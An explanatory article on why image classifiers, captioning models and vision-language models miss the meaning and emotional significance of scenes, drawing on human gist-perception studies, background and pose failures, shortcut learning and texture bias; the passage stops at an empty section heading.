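# Deep neural networks' failures to grasp the overall meaning and emotional significance of scenes

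## What is there to grasp in a scene, and what does a network compute?

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting the numerical weights that connect its successive layers. Since the early 2010s, engineers have trained such networks on photographs to build three kinds of system. An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. A captioning model writes a sentence describing the picture. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in free text. All three can name the objects in a photograph correctly and still miss what is happening in it, why it matters, or what a person would feel on seeing it. Researchers disagree about how fundamental these errors are, partly because the systems keep improving and partly because people also miss a lot, especially when they look only briefly.

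The meaning of a scene is what is happening in it as a whole: who is doing what to whom, why, and what is likely to happen next. Its emotional significance is how it affects the feelings of the people in it or of the person looking at it.

### An empty bed

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man sitting on a chair beside an empty, freshly made hospital bed. He is wearing glasses and holds a second pair, a woman's, in both hands.

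An object detector is a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Here the labels would be something like "person", "chair", "bed", "pillow", "spectacles" and "spectacles", all of them correct. A person who looked for a few seconds would also infer that a woman slept in the bed and no longer needs it. She left without her glasses, which people who need glasses seldom do by choice, and a man close to her has stayed on after the staff changed the sheets. Most viewers would conclude that she has died and that he is grieving, though they would be guessing, since she might be in surgery.

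A second photograph is identical except that a woman in outdoor clothes is standing in the doorway. She is going home. The bed is empty because she has got up, and the man has been looking after her glasses while she dressed. The detector's output gains a second "person" but is otherwise unchanged. The two photographs form a minimal pair, in which a small change in form greatly changes the meaning.

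A system can get four things right or wrong about these photographs, and the woman in the doorway changes some of these things much more than others.

| | Man alone | Woman in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | person, chair, bed, pillow, two pairs of spectacles | the same, and a second person |
| Scene category | hospital room | hospital room |
| Scene meaning | the patient has probably died | the patient is going home |
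| Emotional significance | grief | relief |

These do not each depend on the one before. A system could guess "sad" from dim light without identifying any objects, and it could be right about the man alone for a reason unrelated to him.

In *Understanding scene understanding*, the psychologist Gregory Zelinsky (2013) draws a similar distinction using a photograph of a running race. He suggests that a viewer first takes it for a women's track meet, then sees that one runner has fallen and that others are trying not to trip over her. Then the viewer notices that every runner has one prosthetic leg, and the picture becomes a story about a race for amputees. Zelinsky argues that even a perfect list of the objects and actions in a picture would be a poor approximation of understanding, because a viewer has to select and order the few that matter. A program might combine its detections into "man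 jumping over wall" without identifying why the man is jumping.

This view makes scene meaning hard to score, because an interpretation has no single correct answer, but experimenters can measure how much people agree. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares people's descriptions of a scene with their descriptions of altered versions of it, to find the object that matters most to its meaning. Two groups of five people arrived at the same object 73% of the time. Nineteen vision-language models matched the human choice in 57% to 65% of scenes. The realistic ceiling for a model on this measure is therefore about 73%, and the models fall 8 to 16 percentage points short of it.

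Emotional significance needs to be further divided into depicted emotion, which is what a person in the picture feels, and evoked emotion, which is what the picture makes a viewer feel. The man whose wife is going home is relieved, but a viewer whose own mother did not come home might find the same photograph hard to look at. A picture of the bed in an otherwise empty room depicts no emotion but may evoke a strong one. This distinction affects how to test a model. A question about what the man feels has one answer, even if nobody can check it. People can feel differently about the same picture, so a fair test of evoked emotion compares the model's answer with the distribution of viewers' answers.

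Researchers often record both sorts of feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how strong or activating it is. Terror and quiet grief are both very unpleasant, but terror is much higher in arousal. The two hospital photographs differ mostly in valence.

### What people take in at a glance

Human eyes move to a new spot three or four times a second. Psychologists use "gist" to mean what a person takes in from a split-second glance at a scene, and have spent some fifty years measuring how short that glance can be.

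Mary Potter began this work in the 1970s with rapid sequences of photographs, in which each picture masks the one before. Her viewers could pick out a picture shown for only 125 milliseconds (ms) when given just a name such as "picnic" or "harbor with boats". Since they had never seen the picture, they must have identified what it showed rather than matched shapes or colours. *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) tested this method, rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), at shorter durations. In the first experiment, 32 people watched sequences of six colour photographs at 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms each and said whether one had matched a short name. Some names, such as "bear catching fish" or "children holding hands", specify who is doing what. Half the viewers read the name before the sequence and half only afterwards. Both groups did better than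 chance at every duration, but far from perfectly. After correctly saying yes, viewers who then had to choose between two pictures fitting the name chose the right one 73% of the time.

The 13 ms figure has not held up well, and about 50 ms is a safer estimate. Photographs often contain plain stretches of sky or wall, which do little to interrupt processing of the previous picture. When other experimenters repeated the design with dense patterns of coloured lines between the pictures, viewers did no better than chance at 13 and 27 ms but still succeeded at 53 ms.

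Detecting a named target shows only that a viewer can find what she is looking for. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) tested viewers without giving them a target. They showed 22 students 90 grey-scale photographs of everyday places, each for 27 to 500 ms, followed immediately by a patterned image to stop further processing. The students typed whatever they had seen, and five other people checked all 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes. At 27 or 40 ms, the students wrote mostly about light, dark and simple shapes. At 107 ms, roughly the length of a single glance, they reported people, offices, fields, streets and restaurants about as well as they did at 500 ms. They also reported sports and social interactions, which are closer to scene meaning than a list of objects is, but they had more trouble with dogs and cats.

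The study has two limitations as evidence about the hospital photographs. "About as well" means that a statistical test on five raters' scores found no reliable difference, and a test that small can miss a real one. Fei-Fei and colleagues also chose not to score emotions, so the experiment doesn't show how fast people grasp a scene's emotional meaning. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, a review of attention in scenes, does count emotional valence (neutral, scary, happy) and the identity of whoever is acting among the things that gist can include.

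Psychologists have also studied what people recognize first in a scene. *The Briefest of Glances* (Greene and Oliva, 2009) measured how long a picture must be shown for viewers to classify it correctly 75% of the time. The time ranged from 19 to 67 ms depending on the classification, and performance stopped improving at about 100 ms. Viewers needed less time for global properties, such as whether a space is large or whether a person could walk through it, than for categories such as mountain or lake. This result encouraged the idea that people grasp the whole before the parts.

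Later evidence suggests that viewers do not always recognise the kind of scene first. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* reports that viewers' fastest eye movements distinguish animals before they distinguish kinds of scene. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) repeated the free-report method with 30 people and 70 photographs of human activity. They had predicted that scenes would come first, but scenes came after both general actions and objects. Viewers reached the halfway point of accuracy at 61 ms for general actions (sitting, holding), 68 ms for objects, 84 ms for scenes and about 100 ms for specific actions such as doing pottery. Every photograph had a person at its centre, which may have drawn attention away from the setting. The order seems to depend on the pictures and the question, but all of these thresholds are about a tenth of a second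 or less.

Most of the pictures in these studies showed ordinary situations. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2015), in *What you see is what you expect*, collected 50 photographs of very improbable scenes, such as a press conference under water, and paired each with an ordinary photograph of similar style and content. Viewers needed 47 ms to recognise an ordinary scene as ordinary and 135 ms to recognise an odd one as odd. Some viewers leaned towards answering "probable", but a gap remained (54 against 126 ms) after the experimenters removed the most biased. Viewers also described the scenes in writing, and even when they had seen them for half a second, descriptions of only nine of the 50 odd scenes earned the top score for conveying what was odd. Everyone shown a restaurant with toilets for seats described the restaurant without mentioning the seats, and one viewer mistook a street pillow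 fight for a riot.

A person who glances at the man beside the bed would therefore probably report a man in a hospital room, and perhaps a visit. Nobody has run that experiment, but the spectacles are small, and Zelinsky suggests that viewers may have to look directly at such details before they can build a story on them. People work out over several glances that someone is bereaved. This matters for any comparison with a network, which receives the whole picture at once and equally sharp throughout. Perceiving gist also takes attention. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* reports that people are worse at telling indoor from outdoor scenes when they are also doing a demanding second task.

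People remember less of a scene than they saw. Lin, Pype and colleagues (2010) report in *Enhanced Memory for Scenes Presented at Behaviorally Relevant Points in Time* that understanding a scene takes 100 ms or less, while forming a memory of it takes at least 300 ms more. According to the tutorial *Visual memory*, a viewer remembers about three details after looking at a crowded photograph, but can probably still recall the gist on a walk later.

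Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, tried to generate pictures of what viewers retain from a scene. Their system takes a blurred copy of a photograph, adds sharp information from the spots where a viewer's eyes rested, and generates a new picture from the two. Five seconds after viewing the original, 45 people saw either the same photograph or the generated one for 200 ms and said whether it was the same. They judged the generated picture to be the same 29% of the time. In a follow-up with ten people, the figure was 55%. It fell to 46% when the system used only the blurred copy, and to 8% when it used only the sharp spots. People seem to retain the layout and general sense of a place and to tolerate changes in the rest. Similarity of content predicted a "same" answer better than similarity of edges or texture did, but the best set of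 visual measures explained only about 4% of the variation in answers. The experimenters also left out photographs with people in them because the image generator draws faces and limbs badly, so this method cannot yet test how much viewers retain of who did what to whom.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. The first layer of the network multiplies the numbers in each small patch of the grid by a set of weights, adds up the results and typically replaces any negative total with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. After training, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer computes one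 score for each label the classifier can assign.

Suppose that the list has three labels and that the man beside the bed produces the scores 3, 1 and 0. An operation with the name softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where zₖ is the score of label k and pₖ its probability.

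| Label | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital room | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| bedroom | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| hotel room | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 23.80 | 1.000 |

During training the network also receives the correct label, and its error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss. For a single correct label, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. In the example, where the correct label is "hospital room", the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. Had the correct label been "bedroom", the loss would have been −ln 0.114, or 2.17. The training procedure then calculates the rate at which the loss changes with each score. This rate is the probability minus one for the correct label and the probability itself for every other label, which gives −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042 in the example. To reduce the loss, the procedure adjusts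 the weights to raise the score for "hospital room" and lower the other two, and it repeats this over a large collection of photographs.

With the woman in the doorway, the scores might become 2.8, 1.1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The classifier again answers "hospital room", correctly. It always divides a total probability of one among its three labels, so no setting of the weights could make it output "bereavement" or "going home". Training even discourages the network from distinguishing the two photographs, because both carry the same label.

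The inner layers may still hold some trace of the difference. Researchers can look for one by training a simple classifier on the activity of a late layer. Greene and colleagues ran such a test as a control for their experiment on improbable scenes. They trained a linear classifier on the top-level features of a leading network of 2013 to tell the 50 improbable photographs from the 50 ordinary ones. It got 59% right, which on 100 pictures is not reliably better than guessing. Because the classifier had so few examples to learn from, the result is weak evidence about that network and even weaker evidence about later ones.

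Scenes have too many possible meanings for each to be learned as a separate label. An engineer could add "bereavement" to the list, given enough photographs of it. But 100 kinds of participant and 50 actions already give 100 × 50 × 100, or 500,000, combinations of who does what to whom, without counting the reasons. Most of those combinations would have few or no photographs to learn from.

A second limit is that training lowers the average loss on the photographs in the collection but puts no direct constraint on what the network does with other kinds of photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. If nearly every hospital room in the collection has a metal bed rail, the rail may be enough to produce a high score for "hospital room". The network could then mislabel a hospice with wooden beds, or label a bedroom at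 home as a hospital room because a sick person there has a rented bed with rails.

### From labels to sentences

A captioning model keeps the layers that process the image but chooses a series of words instead of a single label. At each step it computes a softmax over a vocabulary of many thousands of words or word fragments, given the picture and the words so far, and adds one to the sentence. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for each word of a caption that a person wrote. If the caption is "a man sits beside a bed" and the model gives each of the six words a probability of one half, the loss is 6 × 0.693, or about 4.2. The model can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, so it is no longer limited to a fixed list and could write "a man waits to take his wife home". But if the people who wrote the training captions described only what was visible, training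 does little to make the model go beyond that. The basic loss also gives the word that carries the meaning of a scene no more weight than the word "a", and a model can lower it by writing what usually goes with similar pictures, including objects that this picture lacks.

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a large language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Many image encoders cut the picture into small squares and turn each into a list of numbers. The one that Raina and colleagues used divides a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 squares and represents each by 768 numbers. In a common design, another set of weights converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words, and self-attention then combines the picture with the user's question. Self-attention is an operation that mixes information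 between parts of the input, and it differs in important ways from human attention. The tutorial *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) contrasts older vision systems, which produced labels, boxes or outlines, with models that describe images and follow instructions about them. A vision-language model can therefore answer when someone asks why the man is holding the spectacles, and it can draw on what people have written about hospitals, widowers and discharge from a ward. It can answer "He has just lost his wife", but that sentence is likely in any text about a man beside an empty hospital bed, whether or not the model has used the woman in the doorway. A correct answer to the first photograph is therefore more convincing if the model changes it for the second.

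## How do classifiers fail when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar scenes?

Around 2018, several research groups tested image classifiers and object detectors on pictures of familiar objects in unusual places or positions. Most of these networks had learned from either ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, or COCO, in which people have marked 80 kinds of everyday objects. Both collections consist of pictures that people chose to take, so they usually show cows in fields and buses upright.

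The experiments test object recognition, which is a smaller task than grasping the meaning of a scene. But the meaning of a picture often depends on its unusual part. A bus on its side in the road means there has been a crash, and a network that fails to identify the bus misses the main fact about the scene.

### A cow on a beach

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service's top five labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the sea, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three chosen pictures cannot show how often this happens, and "cow" may have been the sixth label.

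A small calculation shows how a background can outweigh an animal. Suppose that the question is whether a picture contains a cow, and that yes and no are equally likely at the start. The shape in the picture is 20 times as common in pictures with a cow as in pictures without one. A beach is 100 times as common in pictures without a cow. If shape and background are independent of each other, both among pictures with cows and among pictures without, the odds multiply:

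(1/1) × (20/1) × (1/100) = 20/100 = 1/5

The odds are now 1 to 5 for a cow, a probability of about 17%.

| Picture | Odds from shape | Odds from background | Combined odds for "cow" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape, plain background | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Same shape on a beach | 20 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Much clearer shape on a beach | 2,000 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

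A classifier can reach the same result by adding scores. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so the score for "cow" is 1.6 below the score for "no cow", which softmax converts to a 17% probability of "cow". A real network does not keep shape and background in two separate terms, but the example shows that a network can respond to a cow's shape and still give the wrong answer. It is impossible to tell from the wrong answer alone whether the network missed the shape or gave the beach too much weight.

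Like the bed rail in the hospital rooms, the beach is a useful cue as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. But a classifier can give the background so much weight that it misidentifies an animal that is clearly visible.

To measure the effect, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal, some single species such as coyotes and others broader groups such as birds. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

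| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The species were the same and occurred in similar proportions, so the surroundings, the lighting and the camera are the likely causes of the gap in error between familiar and new cameras. Cropping cut that gap from 22 percentage points to 11. This suggests that the background caused much of it, although cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input. Even with cropped pictures, the error more than doubled at new cameras.

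More pictures from the same places helped little. Training on all the pictures from the ten cameras, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new cameras by less than three percentage points. The researchers estimated that the classifier needed 500 examples of an animal to reach an error of about 5% at familiar cameras, and 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones. They expected the gap to narrow if the training pictures came from many more than ten cameras.

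Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying them did. The detectors' average precision, a score that rewards finding animals without raising false alarms, fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident result from each burst of pictures, the score was about 85% at both. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) built on this difference by combining a general animal detector with a classifier that learns from a small set of local pictures. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to handle changes of region and tests it on pictures from the African savanna and from the cameras in the American Southwest.

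### An elephant in the living room

A background can also affect an object detector, even though a detector might seem to judge each box separately. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another that showed a living room. They moved it around the room and ran a leading detector on each version. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". In some versions the detector also missed a cup and a book that it had found in the original picture, and in one it labelled a chair "couch".

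To find out how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes for the original objects before and after, and counted a result as changed if the matching boxes overlapped by less than half on average. The pasted object changed the other detections in 20.6% of positions, often because it covered something. In positions where it covered none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5%. Pasted objects can therefore affect detections at a distance, but they do so much less often than the living-room pictures suggest.

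Another test shows how an object's surroundings can affect its label. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out everything outside the rectangular box around the cat, but it changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the rest of the box, leaving only the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". A rectangular box around a cat always includes some background, so the numbers the network computes for the box do too. Each of those numbers also depends on a patch of the picture that can extend well beyond the box.

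Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that some of the distant changes instead result from how a detector discards overlapping boxes. The detector proposes many boxes and keeps only the highest-confidence one in each overlapping cluster. If a pasted object removes one of the kept boxes, a box it had suppressed can reappear and may suppress another in turn. Unnatural edges around the pasted object may also contribute. Unfamiliar pairings, such as elephants with books, cannot fully explain the errors, because similar ones occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same picture.

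Greene, Botros and colleagues found that people are also slower with improbable scenes. But a person can look again, while the detectors in these tests processed each picture only once.

Some newer detectors show a similar weakness. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a user describes in words instead of using a fixed list of labels. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO by using an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads. Even when the added object was always a robot, the detector repeatedly missed it in certain parts of the picture. Detection depended more on an object's location than on what the object was. Detectors can also miss unusual versions of an object. *DASH* (2025), a study of errors in vision-language models, includes examples in which an object detector missed plush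 mice and coloured eggs. Those examples were selected because they were failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

### Buses upside down and bananas on the floor

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) removed the background and changed the object's position, whereas the camera-trap and elephant studies changed the object's surroundings. They bought detailed computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain colour. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. It correctly labelled 83% of the pictures rendered from ordinary viewpoints, so their artificial look did not stop it from recognising most of the objects.

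The researchers then placed each object at random angles and distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right 3.09% of the time. The often-repeated figure that it misclassified 97% of poses comes from this median.

Random sampling gives a bus seen from underneath as much weight as a bus seen from the front, and it includes objects so far away that they look tiny, so the 97% figure doesn't estimate how often the network would be wrong about buses on a road. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, so there may be some that people cannot recognise.

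In a second measurement, whose results are harder to attribute to extreme poses, the researchers started from poses the network had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, caused far fewer errors.

The researchers also tested two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. Both misclassified more than 99% of them, though usually with a different wrong label from Inception-v3's. An object detector trained on COCO misclassified 75.5%. Because these networks have different designs, their shared failures suggest that the problem lies in their training photographs, which seldom show, for example, a bus from below.

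For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects with a phone app, varying both the background and the angle. The 50,000 pictures show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. Recognition networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on *ObjectNet* than on earlier test collections.

Part of that fall occurs because many of the pictures are cluttered, while the classifier has to give one label for the whole picture, as Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset*. He drew boxes around the intended objects in the 113 shared categories and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. He calculated that even if the best published results improved by 30 points, they would still be at least 15 points below those on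 ImageNet. Some pictures also had wrong labels, and some showed objects that people would struggle to name.

Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95% from a pilot study, but participants were asked to mention the objects in the scene. A person who lists everything on a table has an easier task than a network that must guess which item the photographer intended to show. ObjectNet is therefore good evidence that unusual views and settings lower accuracy, but it exaggerates how much less accurate networks were than people.

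### Did larger training sets solve the problem?

Beery and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2018 were "glorified pattern-matching machines". On this view, a network that had learned what a coyote is would recognise one at any camera. A less pessimistic reading is that the networks had learned from too narrow a range of pictures. A child who had only ever seen cows in one field might also hesitate to recognise one at the beach. The two readings imply different results when the training set grows.

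Alcorn and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They retrained AlexNet with pictures of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. The median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories, which were left out of the retraining, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular objects from many sides, but little of this carried over to other objects of the same kind. This favours the pessimistic reading, but 30 objects are very few, and the researchers thought that many more might help.

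Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested networks trained on much larger sets of pictures. They compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 collections of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise, blur or false colours. People saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as "chair" or "dog". Standard networks trained on ImageNet's million or so pictures did worse than people, but several networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures matched or beat them.

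The amount of training data mattered more than anything else the researchers examined. Newer network designs also helped. Learning without labels made little difference by itself. One family of networks trained this way did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast pictures, but ordinary networks did equally well when trained on the same kinds of altered pictures.

This result contradicted a common belief that networks are always more fragile than people when pictures change. It doesn't show how networks handle objects in unfamiliar settings, such as cows on beaches, because the experiment altered how pictures looked but left most objects in their usual settings. The best networks beat people on rotated photographs, for instance, but turning a photograph of a bus upside down doesn't show any new part of the bus, whereas Alcorn and colleagues turned the bus itself, which exposes its underside.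 People also saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most pictures by chance. Both will be right on about 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both wrong on about 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 90.5%. The researchers therefore used a measure called error consistency:

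error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here agreement means both are right or both are wrong. If these two observers agreed on 94% of pictures, their error consistency would be (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. A value of 1 means they always succeed and fail together, and 0 means they do so no more often than expected by chance.

On 12 of the 17 collections, the better networks were more accurate than people but no more similar to them in which pictures they got wrong. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. Larger training sets therefore improved accuracy without always making networks solve the task the way people do. The researchers suggest that networks trained on similar pictures may rely on the same shortcuts, which are cues that work in the training data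 but can fail elsewhere.

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a larger training set improves generalisation or just leaves fewer pictures that are truly unfamiliar. A training set of 940 million photographs may include some cows on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the line between familiar and unfamiliar pictures is blurry for networks trained on huge private collections, although they doubt that those collections included many of the exact alterations in their test. The distinction hardly matters for counting cows, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a network has a concept of a cow that it could apply anywhere. The strongest evidence would come from combinations known to be absent from the training pictures, but few people outside the companies that hold these collections can check what they contain.

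### Right once or right every time

Researchers can also test generalisation by asking a model several versions of the same easy question. A model that can count the cups in one picture should be able to do so again later, and in a slightly different picture. Alcorn and colleagues applied this idea to single objects by rotating them slightly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied it to large models that answer in free text. Google's exam has 136 families of four closely related questions. Of these 544 questions, 316 include a picture. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

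The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and across all four questions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. A much weaker model scored 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on a lenient version of the measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once, so they could do the task but not consistently.

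The size of the drop suggests that the best models' errors cluster in certain families, with none in most of the others. If passing a family takes four correct attempts at each of four questions, a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would pass with a probability of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The best models did far better than that.

Current models have largely overcome several of the early failures. The best classifiers now do at least as well as people who only glance at an image with noise, blur or faded colours. Vision-language models can report a cow and a beach together. A model that can usually answer questions about individual letters in a neon sign is also very unlikely to miss a large cow because the sea is behind it. This is an inference from a harder task, since the exam does not specifically test objects in unusual places. The 97% figure for unusual poses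 and the vanishing elephant describe networks from 2018 or earlier, so they are not error rates for current models.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the remaining errors in the exam to visual perception, though only 58% of the questions include pictures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text, perhaps because the visual information was already missing or wrong when the reasoning began.

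The exam's error rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general, because its writers built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, in May or June 2026. Counting mugs also differs from understanding a scene, since a model could get the number wrong and still know that the picture shows a café. Errors about position may be more serious, because the meaning of a scene can depend on where someone is. In the second hospital photograph, a model that placed the woman in the bed instead of the doorway would identify every object correctly but describe a visit to a patient, when the woman is about to go home.

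## Why can a network name the objects and miss the whole?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, so the network may come to rely on any cue that helps do this. If the elephants in the training pictures all have grey, wrinkled skin, a small patch of skin may be enough to label them correctly. Training then does little to make the network learn how trunk, legs and ears fit together. This could also explain why a system can list everything in a photograph but miss what is going on in it. There is good evidence for this explanation for single objects, at least in classifiers from the 2010s, but much less for whole scenes.

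### Any cue that works

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate the pictures in at least three ways: by the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When location no longer matched category, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to classify by location.

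Shape was what the researchers call the intended solution, and location was a shortcut. Nothing in the training pictures marks the difference, because "intended" describes what people want from the network. The paper sorts the possible rules by the pictures they get right:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | wrong | wrong | wrong |
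| Overfitted | right | wrong | wrong |
| Shortcut | right | right | wrong |
| Intended | right | right | right |

Developers usually test a network on new pictures of the same kind, which cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution.

The loss helps explain why an easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one. In the earlier hospital example, the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.844, and the loss changed with that label's score at a rate of −0.156. Suppose texture alone raises the probability of "elephant" to 0.99. The rate is then −0.01, about a sixteenth as large, so training barely changes the weights any further, and learning to use shape would reduce the error very little. Which cues are easy depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the picture, could not have used the location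 of the stars.

A medical case shows how hard a shortcut can be to notice. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from others. It could identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. The token has as little to do with pneumonia as a beach has to do with cows. Elephant skin is a subtler case because it is a real attribute of elephants. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the error there is to treat one attribute as the whole definition.

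Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one maze seemed to distinguish colours that they can hardly see, but experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. The paper borrows Morgan's Canon from animal psychology, advising against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. That is a sensible default, but experimenters have to vary the cues separately to show that a particular network uses a shortcut.

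### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The network ResNet-50 labelled that cat "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

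The experiment used 1,280 of these pictures, drawn from 16 categories. People saw each picture for 300 ms, then a noise pattern, and then picked a category. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The table counts only answers that matched the picture's shape or its texture.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
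| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%. The same design could therefore learn to use shape, but did not need to when trained on ordinary photographs.

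In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that these percentages don't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the repainted pictures and the texture in 21%. Many of the pictures are also hard for people. The study's 88 participants agreed far less about the textures than about the shapes, so the human preference for shape may partly reflect textures that people couldn't make out. With clearer pictures that showed one cue at a time, the networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

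The original table therefore exaggerates the contrast between people and networks. The retraining result is more reliable. The retrained network also put the right label among its five most probable for 79% of new repainted pictures, where texture was no help, so its higher share of shape answers did not come only from becoming worse at recognising textures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that another kind of training, which adds guidance from language, also moved classifiers markedly from texture towards shape in a test on a reduced version of ImageNet.

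### A classifier that ignores positions

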